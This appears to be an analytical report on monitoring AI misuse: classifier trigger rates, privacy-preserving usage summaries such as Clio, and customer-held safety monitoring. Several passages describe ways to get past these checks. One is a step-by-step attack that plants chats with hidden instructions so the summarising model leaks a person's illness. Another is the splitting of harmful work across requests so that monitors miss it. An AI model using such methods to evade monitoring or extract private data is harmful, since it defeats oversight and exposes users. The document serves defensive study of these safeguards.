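A classifier's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful requests it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless requests it flags. Measuring either rate on real traffic requires knowing which requests were actually harmful, so most published figures measure something easier.

Anthropic published early results in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). On 5,000 conversations sampled from its consumer app, its classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

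The December 2025 system uses much less compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that it takes about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a full classifier on every exchange, and 3.5% of the compute used by their version of the older design. If that older design added roughly as much compute as the January 2025 system, the new one adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

The fall in the flag rate from 0.38% to 0.05% is misleading as a measure of improved accuracy, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design flagged only 0.073% of live traffic. An intermediate version flagged 0.036%, less than the final one. The final system's advantages are its lower cost and how hard it is to get past. Paid testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts trying, and found only one attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

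If nearly all traffic is harmless, a 0.05% trigger rate means the system can't have flagged much more than 0.05% of harmless requests. The false positive rate may be lower, since some of those flags may have been correct. We can't tell from the trigger rate how many harmful requests the system missed.

OpenAI reports a test in which SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, sent GPT-6 Astra biology requests that SecureBio had already sorted into those the system should refuse and those it should allow. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 1% for Sol. These figures include refusals by the model itself, and harmless questions in a biology test probably look more suspicious than most ordinary requests, so the share of harmless requests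 refused in normal use is likely to be lower.

The true positive rate (TPR) also depends on who is attacking. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts. By contrast, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier specifically against that technique and then blocked it more than 99% of the time. A provider could truthfully advertise the 99% figure, but customers could infer little from it about how well the safeguards would block the next technique.

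### Why most flags are false

Let p be the share of requests that are harmful. The classifier flags a fraction TPR of these and a fraction FPR of all the others, so:

trigger rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

The correct flags make up p × TPR of all requests. Dividing this by the trigger rate gives the share of flags that are correct, which statisticians call precision:

share of flags that are correct = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

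Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a week, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The classifier flags 90 of the harmful requests and about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, so only about 0.9% of its flags are correct. A reviewer who read every flagged request would read about 111 harmless requests for every harmful one.

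A higher true positive rate would barely help. Even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful requests, only 1% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would help much more, leaving about 1,090 flags, 8% of them correct.

If misuse doubles from 100 harmful requests a week to 200, the number of flags rises by about 90, to 10,180. But the count also varies by chance, typically by about its square root, or 100, if requests trigger the classifier independently of one another. The provider therefore could not reliably distinguish a week with twice as much misuse from a normal one.

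Comparing each week with the week before is even less reliable, because chance affects both counts. The typical difference between two weeks is about 142 flags. A common rule of thumb is to take a change seriously once it reaches twice that amount, and harmful requests would have to increase roughly fourfold to cause such a rise. Real traffic probably varies more than this, since people often send similar requests in bursts.

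### Counting flags by customer

The 100 extra harmful requests might all come from one customer that sends 10,000 requests a week. That customer would normally trigger about 10 flags, all false. The misuse would raise that to about 100, and the provider would notice immediately. The table shows how the same misuse looks when the provider pools different amounts of traffic.

| Traffic counted together | Flags in a normal week | Flags with the extra misuse | Typical chance variation |
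|---|---|---|---|
| Whole service, 10 million requests | 10,090 | 10,180 | 100 |
| Large customer, 1 million requests | 1,000 | 1,090 | 32 |
| Small customer, 10,000 requests | 10 | 100 | 3 |
| One user, 200 requests | 0.2 | 90 | Less than 1 |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row, but harmful requests make up 1% of the small customer's traffic and only a tiny share of the whole service's, so about 90% of the small customer's flags are correct. Trigger rates are therefore informative when they are tied to an identifiable customer.

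Intermediaries weaken this signal. If 400 businesses each sent 10,000 requests through one software firm's account, as with the document assistant, the 90 extra flags would be added to about 4,000 others. That total would typically vary by about 63 by chance, so the provider would probably overlook the increase.

The provider must also decide how many flags should prompt an investigation. If the 10 million requests came from 1,000 customers of the smaller size, and the provider investigated everyone with at least 20 flags in a week, it would investigate three or four innocent customers every week by chance. Raising the threshold to 25 would reduce that to about one every five months. Both thresholds would catch the customer with 100 flags, but they would not reliably catch a customer who sent five harmful requests, or an attacker who spread 100 requests over 50 accounts, adding about two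 flags to each.

### Why a rate can change when misuse does not

A safety classifier's false positive rate depends heavily on what the customer does. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and the classifier often caught everyday health questions, such as what a lab result means. A clinic could therefore have had a trigger rate far above 5%, while a law firm's was close to zero.

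The safeguards evidently also interfered with many harmless questions in independent tests. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in tests affected by the safeguards. The size of the drop depends on how the testers scored blocked answers, so it can't be converted into a trigger rate.

Trigger rates also depend on whether they are measured per session or per request, because a session can contain many requests and one flag is enough to count the whole session. If each session had 20 requests with an equal and independent chance of a flag, a rate of 5% per session would mean about 0.26% per request.

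Comparing a customer with its own past is therefore fairer than comparing it with the average. Even then, its rate may have changed because the provider changed the threshold or the classifier. The classifier that Anthropic introduced after the Amazon report flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, so a software company's rate could have jumped in July without any change in its work. In August, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests. With the same reduction, a clinic that had 200 such blocks a week would have had about 30.

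Switching models has a similar effect. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. A customer that moves from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 will probably see its trigger rate rise even if it sends the same requests.

A change in the mix of customers can also change the total number of flags. Suppose a security firm joins the service and sends 10,000 requests a week, and the classifier flags 20% of them. The firm adds 2,000 flags a week, more than twenty times as many as the doubling of misuse added.

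The provider's response to earlier flags can also raise later trigger rates. OpenAI may apply stricter blocking to an account it considers risky, and the same requests are then likely to produce more flags. Security firms with special access should see fewer flags, since providers permit more of their work. But Anthropic warns approved users that they may still be blocked from doing work that their access allows.

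A classifier's trigger rate can fall while misuse grows. If attackers learn to evade the classifier, its true positive rate (the share of misuse it flags) drops, and the provider may count fewer flags.

A trigger rate of zero may mean that the classifiers were not running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this happened from May 2025 to April 2026 on Anthropic's platforms for collecting human feedback, to which about 50,000 people had access. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. At the 0.05% rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on ordinary traffic, the 133 million exchanges on these platforms would have produced about 66,000 flags. The contractors' work may have been quite different from ordinary use, but working classifiers would clearly have flagged some of it.

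Gaps in coverage can also be deliberate. OpenAI doesn't apply its misalignment monitor to GPT-6 Astra in the Chat Completions interface, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. If a customer moved to that interface, the number of times its use triggered this monitor would fall to zero.

As asimovaddendum argues, records of triggered filters can show regulators that the safeguards a company has promised exist in practice. These records are good evidence that a filter is running, but to show how well it works, the provider would also need to test it with requests known to be harmful.

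A provider can rule out some of these causes by running the old and new classifiers on the same traffic for a week or two. If only the new classifier's trigger rate jumps, the change of classifier is the likely cause. This method also works under zero data retention.

### What a customer's rate discloses

False positives depend on the subject of a customer's work, so someone who sees the trigger rate can learn about that work without reading any of it. Separate rates for each subject reveal more. Suppose a provider counts flags for drugs and self-harm separately. An addiction clinic will probably have a high rate for drugs, and a psychiatric clinic a high rate for self-harm. If the self-harm rate for a school's counselling service triples in a week, an outsider could reasonably guess that something has happened at the school.

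How often a security firm triggers the hacking classifier is a rough measure of how many break-ins it carries out for clients. Anthropic's published list of activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block includes penetration testing, in which a firm attacks a client's systems with permission, and writing code that exploits a weakness. Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals do this work daily, but it intends to block it until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. The classifiers aren't meant to block defensive work such as analysing logs or responding to an attack. A rise in the firm's rate could therefore mean that it has won a large testing contract, and the timing might suggest which client hired it.

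For other businesses, a change in the trigger rate may reveal more than the rate itself. In August 2026, Fable 5 still blocked requests in toxicology and molecular design. If a food company that has never triggered the biology classifier starts triggering it several times a day, it may be investigating a contamination. A chemicals company with the same pattern may be starting to develop drugs. An investor would like to know either before the company announces it.

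The guesses can also be wrong, and a customer can't easily correct a guess it doesn't know about. Before the August update, an ordinary clinic might have triggered the biology classifier at a rate that looked alarming next to other customers' rates. A provider that stored only the rate would have no text it could use to clear the clinic.

### Small groups and successive figures

When a group is small, its trigger rate may describe one person. If a clinic has three doctors and only one works on Sunday, Sunday's flags for drugs all come from that doctor's requests. The clinic's manager, who knows the rota, would need nothing else to identify the doctor. (Whether a rate of this kind is personal data in law is a separate question.)

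Figures for larger groups can reveal the same thing if someone compares two of them. Suppose a company's dashboard reports 9 self-harm flags for all 51 people in an office and 7 for the 50 who are not managers. The one manager must have triggered the other 2.

Comparing running totals over time can also reveal whether a single request was flagged. If the total is 412 requests and 9 flags at 10:00, and 413 requests and 10 flags a minute later, the new request must have set off the classifier. A colleague who saw who was using the product at that moment would then know something sensitive about that person, or think they did, since the flag may well be false.

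### Minimum group sizes and added noise

One common protection is to withhold any figure about a group below a minimum size, such as 20 users. This would hide the Sunday doctor but not the manager, because groups of 50 and 51 are both above the minimum. The provider also has to withhold some figures about larger groups, so that people can't work out a missing figure by subtraction.

Minimum sizes also make misuse harder to detect. If the provider had to combine 100 small customers before looking at their rate, the 90 extra flags would be mixed in with about 1,000 others. The provider might still notice the increase, but it wouldn't know which of the 100 customers to contact.

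Another protection is to add a random number, positive or negative, to each count. In one standard method, the provider first caps the number of flags that it counts for each person. It then draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero, whose width it sets as follows:

scale of the noise = m / ε

Here m is the cap and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. A smaller ε protects people more. The typical size of the noise is about 1.4 (√2) times the scale. With ε = 1, adding or removing one person's flags changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most about 2.7. Statisticians call this guarantee differential privacy.

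With a cap of 20 flags per person and ε = 1, the noise is typically about 28 flags. This hardly matters for the whole service's total of 10,090, which already varies by about 100 by chance. The noise also makes it very hard to learn anything about the manager by subtracting 7 from 9. But a customer that normally has 10 flags would get a figure that is mostly noise and often negative.

The method is also bad at exposing a lone attacker. Suppose one person sends all 100 harmful requests and gets 90 flags. The cap limits the count to 20 of them, so the customer's total rises from 10 to about 30, a smaller change than the typical noise. Raising the cap to 90 would count every flag but also increase the typical noise to about 127. No choice of cap avoids this problem, because differential privacy limits how much any one person, including an attacker, can affect the result.

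Misuse is easier to detect when several people are involved. If ten employees each sent ten harmful requests, none would reach the cap of 20, and the customer's count would rise by about 90. Typical noise is 28, so the provider would probably notice the increase.

Repeated publication weakens the protection. If a provider published the same count 100 times with fresh noise each time, anyone could average the results and reduce the typical noise from 28 to less than 3. The provider can avoid this by drawing the noise once and reusing the result. Weekly figures are harder to protect because each describes new data, often about the same people. In the worst case, the values of ε add up, so 52 weekly figures with ε = 1 give a total of 52, which provides practically no guarantee of privacy. To keep the total for the year at 1, the provider would need 52 times as much noise in each weekly figure,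 or about 1,470 flags. With that much noise, even the total for the whole service would show only very large changes.

A provider could instead use exact counts for its own alarms, let only a few investigators see those counts, and add noise only to the figures it shares more widely. It could then find the small customer with 100 flags, but the investigators could also see the clinic's exact rate of self-harm flags.

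## Summaries of use that hide individual conversations

A trigger rate covers only the kinds of misuse a provider has already trained a classifier to find. To learn what else people do with its model, the provider has to examine the conversations in some form, but staff who read them would see medical letters, job applications and unpublished code. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool Anthropic built to avoid this. Claude reads the conversations, and staff see only descriptions of large groups of them.

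### How Clio works

Clio (short for "Claude insights and observations") takes a sample of conversations and processes it in six steps:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other private details.
2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for answers with similar meanings. A standard method called k-means then sorts the conversations into clusters around shared centres.
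3. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. A further model, the auditor, scores each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that reveal too much.
6. Clio arranges the clusters, often thousands of them, under broader headings that an analyst can browse.

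Suppose a doctor pastes a referral letter into Claude's consumer app and asks for a summary. The first step might reduce this to "summarise a medical letter". The analyst would then see the title and size of a cluster, such as "Summarise and explain medical documents", but not the letter or the patient's name.

Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly, so a description fails their privacy standard if it points to a small group, such as a business with 15 staff, even if it names nobody. They estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so a provider can afford to repeat the analysis often.

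### Tests of accuracy and privacy

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 conversations that Claude wrote in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, its accuracy was 84%. These conversations were probably tidier than real ones, since Claude wrote each to fit one topic. Staff who checked real data judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there.

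In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, the auditor rated about 10% of the raw conversations as identifying a person or a specific group. This share fell to about 1.5% after the first step and to zero in the final cluster descriptions. In a separate test, the auditor classified 98% of 1,237 examples correctly. But the same kind of auditor both removes bad descriptions and measures how many remain, so any private detail it doesn't recognise will pass both times.

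### Anthropic Insights

In August 2026 Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and published the results of a pilot with outside researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, each wrote their own questions. Claude answered each team's questions for about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers received only the clusters and percentages.

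The Stanford team found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated consequential work, which affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. The finding depends on Claude's judgement of what counts as consequential, and nobody could check that judgement against the text of the conversations. The teams had tested their questions on the public WildChat conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

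Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question asks for a flaw in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. Claude also tends to assume the worst in its descriptions, so it may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore advises against using the clusters to measure how common a harm is. To measure that, a provider would do better to have the model choose from fixed categories, including one for "nothing notable".

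### The ChatGPT study

OpenAI's best-known study of use, *How People Use ChatGPT*, relies on fixed categories. The September 2025 working paper, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, analysed about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025. A program called Privacy Filter first removed personal details. Language models then labelled the messages with five classifiers, which covered such things as whether a message concerned work, its topic and the user's intent. According to the HBS AI Institute, part of Harvard Business School, no one on the research team saw the content of any message.

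United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked the model to perform a task and 11% were for self-expression. About a tenth of messages involved tutoring. The team reported results only for groups of at least 100 users.

Fixed labels can miss a use that nobody thought to list, and Clio's open descriptions are good at finding such uses. Fixed labels still depend on a model's judgement, and the classifiers can mislabel ambiguous or multilingual messages.

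The sample left out business and education accounts, people under 18 and anyone who wasn't logged in. The results in the Clio paper and the 2026 pilot also leave out business customers, including everyone who uses Claude through the API. The document assistant and its 400 businesses would therefore appear in none of these studies, even though a mistake in this kind of professional use could do serious harm.

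### How private details can leak

The simplest leak occurs when a summary quotes a conversation. Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in 3,000 artificial conversations. When the summaries quoted examples, 50 of the 52 clusters containing planted strings revealed at least one. Mehta then withheld clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and deleted text that matched known patterns. No planted strings remained, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The result somewhat overstates the protection, because Mehta's patterns included ones for the planted strings. They wouldn't catch an identifying description such as "the only vet in the village".

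Clio doesn't quote conversations, so an attacker has to work harder. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, built a local copy of Clio and tried to learn a particular person's disease from its summaries. Their attacker knows the person's age, sex and one symptom, and proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker writes a chat that mentions these details, so that Clio is likely to group it with the person's own chat.
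2. The chat also contains hidden instructions telling the summarising model to include the disease.
3. If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker submits 49 such chats. If the real chat joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio publishes a description.
4. The attacker looks for a description with the matching details and reads off the disease.

Annamalai and colleagues tested this on 100 artificial medical chats, each mixed in turn with 1,000 chats from WildChat. With Claude models running the copy, their best version of the attack found the right disease for 39% of the targets, compared with 22% for guessing from the known details alone. A more cautious version, which answered only when a description matched, answered for 17% of the targets and was right every time.

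The attack weakened as the sample grew. With 100,000 chats and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the cautious version gave an answer for only 2% of targets, though those answers were again all correct.

Across four families of models, the cautious attack extracted a disease from 163 clusters, and the auditor flagged none of them. It gave more than half of these clusters the top score for privacy, on the grounds that age and sex are common information and that the descriptions contained no names.

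Anthropic considers planted chats an unlikely threat. It publishes the sampling period only after a study ends, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act, and the planted chats would have to be picked by random sampling and pass human review. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would need to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, and the target's own chat would still have only a 0.1% chance of being there. The live tool also requires a minimum number of accounts. Annamalai and colleagues reply that opening the data to outside researchers gives more people a motive to attack and advance knowledge of a study's design.

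Anthropic also commissioned a privacy audit from a team at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify users from the pilot's clusters, and failed. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic now plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. The audit is good evidence that an outsider can't easily identify people from what Anthropic published. It doesn't rule out the attack Annamalai and colleagues describe, because the Imperial team worked from finished clusters and planted no conversations. Even if planting is impractical, it is a problem that the layer auditing cluster descriptions can approve one containing a single person's age, sex and illness.

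### Formal guarantees

Clio's protection depends on models following instructions to leave out private details. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, a paper from September 2026, treats summaries made this way as non-private, even when a program has redacted the records first. Differential privacy, which adds random noise as described earlier for trigger rates, gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on a model following instructions. Tamkin and colleagues thought it would be hard to apply to rich written descriptions, but Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google found a way to do so in *Urania* (2025).

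Urania finds its cluster centres with a noisy version of k-means, then adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and gives only the most frequent keywords to another model, which writes the cluster's description. That model isn't given any conversations, so hidden instructions can't make it repeat one.

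Each noisy stage adds to the total ε, and adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to about e^ε. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. The totals below are sums of the ε values they report, including 1 for building the keyword list.

| Setting | Total ε | Topics covered |
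|---|---|---|
| No noise | Unlimited | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

Even the strictest setting allows a factor of about 148, which is a weak theoretical guarantee, and it loses nearly all the topics. Noise affects small clusters most, so unusual uses are probably among the first to disappear. A model asked to compare individual summaries chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time, but this is weak evidence of quality because it gave both kinds an average score below 1.4 out of 5.

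Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania at even looser settings. With Claude models, the share of correct answers fell from 100% against Clio to 65% at ε = 50 and 48% at ε = 25. (Kairouz is an author of both papers.)

By November 2026 Google had a far stronger guarantee on real data. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people made or edited images. They report a total ε of at most 0.04, so one conversation can change the probability of any result by only about 4%. Random sampling probably helps a lot, because a conversation that is unlikely to enter the sample is also unlikely to affect the result. They still published roughly 800 clusters, after dropping any with fewer than 50 conversations.

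The guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so it is weaker for a person who has many. For someone with 50 conversations in the period, the values add up to ε = 2, so including their conversations could change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to about 7. Liu and colleagues describe protecting each user as an open problem. For privacy reasons, Tucker-Ray and colleagues could not check the model's labels against the conversations, so they treat their percentages as rough indications.

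### What summaries show and what they miss

Summaries are best at revealing uses that nobody predicted, such as the Gemini cluster titled "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores". They can also show differences between groups and changes over time. Clio found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to be about elder care, and METR took its sample from the weeks before and after a model release so that it could compare the two periods.

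Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to find mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers, some of which had flagged the combat statistics of characters in the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons as harmful. They also used it to find a network of accounts producing keywords to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but many accounts were making the same request about the same topic.

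One person's attempt to build a weapon won't form a cluster, however serious it is, and Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding such rare cases. Raising the minimum cluster size protects more people but hides more uses. A provider can't treat a missing cluster as proof that something isn't happening.

Usage summaries also do not show what happened after the conversation. If the doctor's summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, the conversation is still grouped with thousands of others about medical documents, and that description is accurate whether or not the patient is harmed.

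The method also requires access to the conversations. Anthropic excludes organisations with zero data retention, and it cannot summarise conversations when another company runs the model and keeps the records.

### Tracing a cluster back to accounts

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the auditor, and it can link the results to individual accounts. These runs also include some API traffic. A few authorised staff can see the results, and designated reviewers may read flagged conversations. In the search-engine case, Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts.

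Staff can learn from a research summary that many people ask about something, but in a safety run they can also identify those people. Both uses rely on largely the same software, and Anthropic still holds the conversations behind a research cluster, so its access rules are what protect users from being traced. If Anthropic finds policy violations in a research run, its standard practice is to pass the aggregated data to its safety team.

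Clustering errors matter more when a cluster is used to identify individual users. If 3% of the conversations in a cluster of 1,000 don't belong there, 30 conversations may bring innocent users under suspicion, and a cluster description that assumes the worst could make those users look guilty. Anthropic says it takes no automatic action based on clusters alone. That protects users from a wrongful ban, but a reviewer may have to read an innocent person's conversation to clear them.

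A provider could not trace a formally private summary back to the conversations behind it. Liu and colleagues kept a record of which conversation belonged to which summary to evaluate Urania, but releasing that record would break the privacy guarantee. A provider that wants formal privacy and also wants to be able to find an attacker therefore needs a second system that can identify people.

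## Monitoring data that the customer holds

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a system in which a program checks a business customer's conversations together for misuse, but the provider's staff cannot read them. The conversations can stay in storage that the customer controls. Both companies wanted to offer zero data retention on their strongest models and still catch attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic had introduced its 30-day rule to catch such attacks.

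### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing (PSP), which the company was then testing with early customers. Suppose the software firm with the document assistant used an OpenAI model under this system:

1. The doctor's request reaches OpenAI, which runs the model and returns the summary. OpenAI's existing classifiers check this request by itself.
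2. The prompt and the answer go into storage that the software firm controls.
3. OpenAI's automated system reads related requests together and looks for patterns.
4. If it finds a risk, the firm gets the full alert. OpenAI gets only the alert's category and severity.
5. The firm investigates in its own records, and OpenAI decides whether to restrict the firm's access.

The patterns include repeated attempts to get past safeguards, coordination between accounts, and threats disguised as routine research. OpenAI also wants to catch AI agents that carry on after their user has told them to stop. OpenAI doesn't specify in the announcement whose computers run the program that reads the stored text.

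OpenAI offers a second form, in which it stores the content itself. By November 2026 it called this "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing" (formerly "Eyes Off"). The content is encrypted and not routinely reviewed by people, and OpenAI may move a customer to this storage after written notice. In August the company promised that customers would control the encryption keys and that its own staff would have no copy. The November terms mention encryption but not who holds the keys.

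Under Private Retention, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests. Sampling limits how much text OpenAI holds, but it could also make it harder to find attacks that are split across requests. If OpenAI sampled one request in ten and an attacker divided a task into two harmless-looking requests, OpenAI would store both only 1% of the time. The program could still connect them if it kept some information about the requests it did not store. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without keeping some information.

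OpenAI's Agents interface is not eligible for either form of PSP, although OpenAI built PSP partly because of long agent tasks. A company can still run its own agents through the Responses interface. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* adds that PSP doesn't extend to consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero data retention.

OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By early November, its documentation contained terms for both forms and referred customers to an appendix of the white paper. The terms don't include the number of customers who use PSP.

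To use zero data retention with PSP, a customer must set up its own storage and meet further technical requirements. The software firm, which had never kept its users' prompts, would now hold letters about the clinic's patients, along with documents from 399 other businesses. It would have to protect them from thieves and might have to hand them over in a lawsuit. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, which appeared before either system was widely available, notes that neither company had addressed whether a court could order such logs to be handed over in a suit against the AI company.

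### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, after working on the design with more than 100 customers. One group it consulted was the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Scott DePasquale, who runs the centre, said eight members worked out what a bank would need before it could use the strongest models. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, they had to settle who holds the data and the keys, what the automated review can see, and when a person may look at the data.

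The customers got much of what they wanted. They can keep the data in their existing cloud accounts, so they don't have to add Anthropic to the firms that store it, and their own staff review the alerts. But these were mostly large companies, many with security teams that already watch for dishonest employees. A small software firm may have nobody to review alerts. The customers also had more reason to protect their own data than to ask how Anthropic would catch a dishonest customer.

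When Anthropic put EFS into public beta in November, it worked as follows:

1. Anthropic, or the cloud company that runs the model, processes the request and transfers the prompt and answer to the customer's cloud storage. Neither keeps a copy after the transfer.
2. The customer encrypts the data with its own keys, decides who has access and records who looks. Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) gives the storage period as 30 days.
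3. A program analyses a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons, or a stolen key.
4. If it finds a pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains neither prompts nor answers. The customer collects the case from its storage or through an API, and can feed it into the software its security team already uses.
5. The customer's staff look up the conversations and decide what to do.

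Who runs the program depends on the platform. Pogorelec reports that on Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leave its environment. On Anthropic's own platform, Anthropic operates them. Anthropic warns customers that their cloud company may charge for data that leave its network (egress), so in some set-ups the program probably reads the text outside the customer's cloud.

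Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are three separate options. A company that wants no review by Anthropic's staff needs to choose fully automated review, which doesn't come with the storage. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, and the options don't change the model's behaviour or price.

### What Anthropic still receives

Anthropic still sees some information under EFS. On its own platform, it must process each prompt to produce an answer, and its real-time classifiers check each request. Under its zero-retention arrangements, Anthropic keeps the classifier results to enforce its usage policy. It also knows which organisation holds the account.

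Alerts about patterns across many requests, however, go directly to the customer, according to Anthropic's announcement. The announcement does not mention a copy for Anthropic, or even a short label like the one OpenAI receives. If Anthropic gets neither, it could know that a company's individual requests had triggered few flags but not that the company's security team had been alerted to a months-long break-in.

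The EFS rollout began on 23 November, but Microsoft Foundry was not yet supported two days later. EFS was in public beta by the end of the month, but not every business could use it. Anthropic decides which organisations are eligible, and its application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, states that applying does not guarantee access.

Customers still waiting for EFS could accept the default 30-day retention or, if eligible, use the temporary exemption that Anthropic had introduced in September. Anthropic allowed some products built on Claude to extend the exemption to their own business customers under agreed terms, so the software firm could not assume that its 400 customers would qualify. Anthropic could also change or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

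Under AWS's published terms, eligible Bedrock customers have zero retention until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep all traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. If a customer lets AWS send requests to other regions, AWS stores the text in the region that processed it. A German hospital with a rule about where patient data may go would need to check this setting as well as the retention period.

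### The two systems compared

| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | Customer's storage, or encrypted storage at OpenAI | Customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, as OpenAI announced it in August | The customer, if it chooses this option |
| Who operates the program | OpenAI | Anthropic, AWS or Google, depending on the platform |
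| What the provider learns | Category and severity of each alert, plus results from checks on single requests | Results from checks on single requests; no announced copy of alerts about patterns |
| What the customer gets | The full alert | A Safety Case without prompts or answers |
| Who reviews the content | The customer's staff; OpenAI's only if the customer shares it | The customer's staff |
| Who can suspend access | OpenAI | Anthropic, under its usage policy |
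| Progress by December 2026 | Terms in force for both forms; number of users not public | Public beta since late November; Foundry to follow |

The row on what the provider learns matters most for catching misuse. A week before Anthropic announced EFS, Gogia contrasted the company's 30-day rule with OpenAI's design, in which he said the customer holds the case and the vendor holds the alert. Anthropic appears to have gone further than OpenAI with EFS, since the customer holds both the case and the alert.

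### A customer that is itself the abuser

Both systems work best when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a key stolen from a bank, the bank wants to know, and its staff can probably tell faster than Anthropic whether the requests came from one of their engineers. The same applies to a dishonest employee, unless that employee receives the alerts.

Suppose a small company gets approval for zero retention and then uses the model to plan break-ins. Under EFS, the Safety Case would go to the company planning them, which would ignore it. Anthropic's approval process may keep out many such companies, and its real-time classifiers still check every request. If they catch enough, Anthropic can suspend the account. But a careful attacker would split up the work so that no single request looked suspicious, which is the kind of attack EFS is meant to find. Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement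 what happens if a customer ignores a flag.

OpenAI could respond better because it would see that the company had set off a severe alert for hacking, and it could restrict access without reading anything. It could also use its Safety Retention clause, which lets staff read flagged content from a particular customer. But it must first notify the customer in writing, and an abuser who is notified will probably stop or move to another account. The older conversations would still be in the abuser's storage.

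Anthropic could close much of this gap by having its program send a similar label. Anthropic would then also learn something about honest customers, for the same reasons that it does from trigger rates.

### Alarms that the provider cannot check

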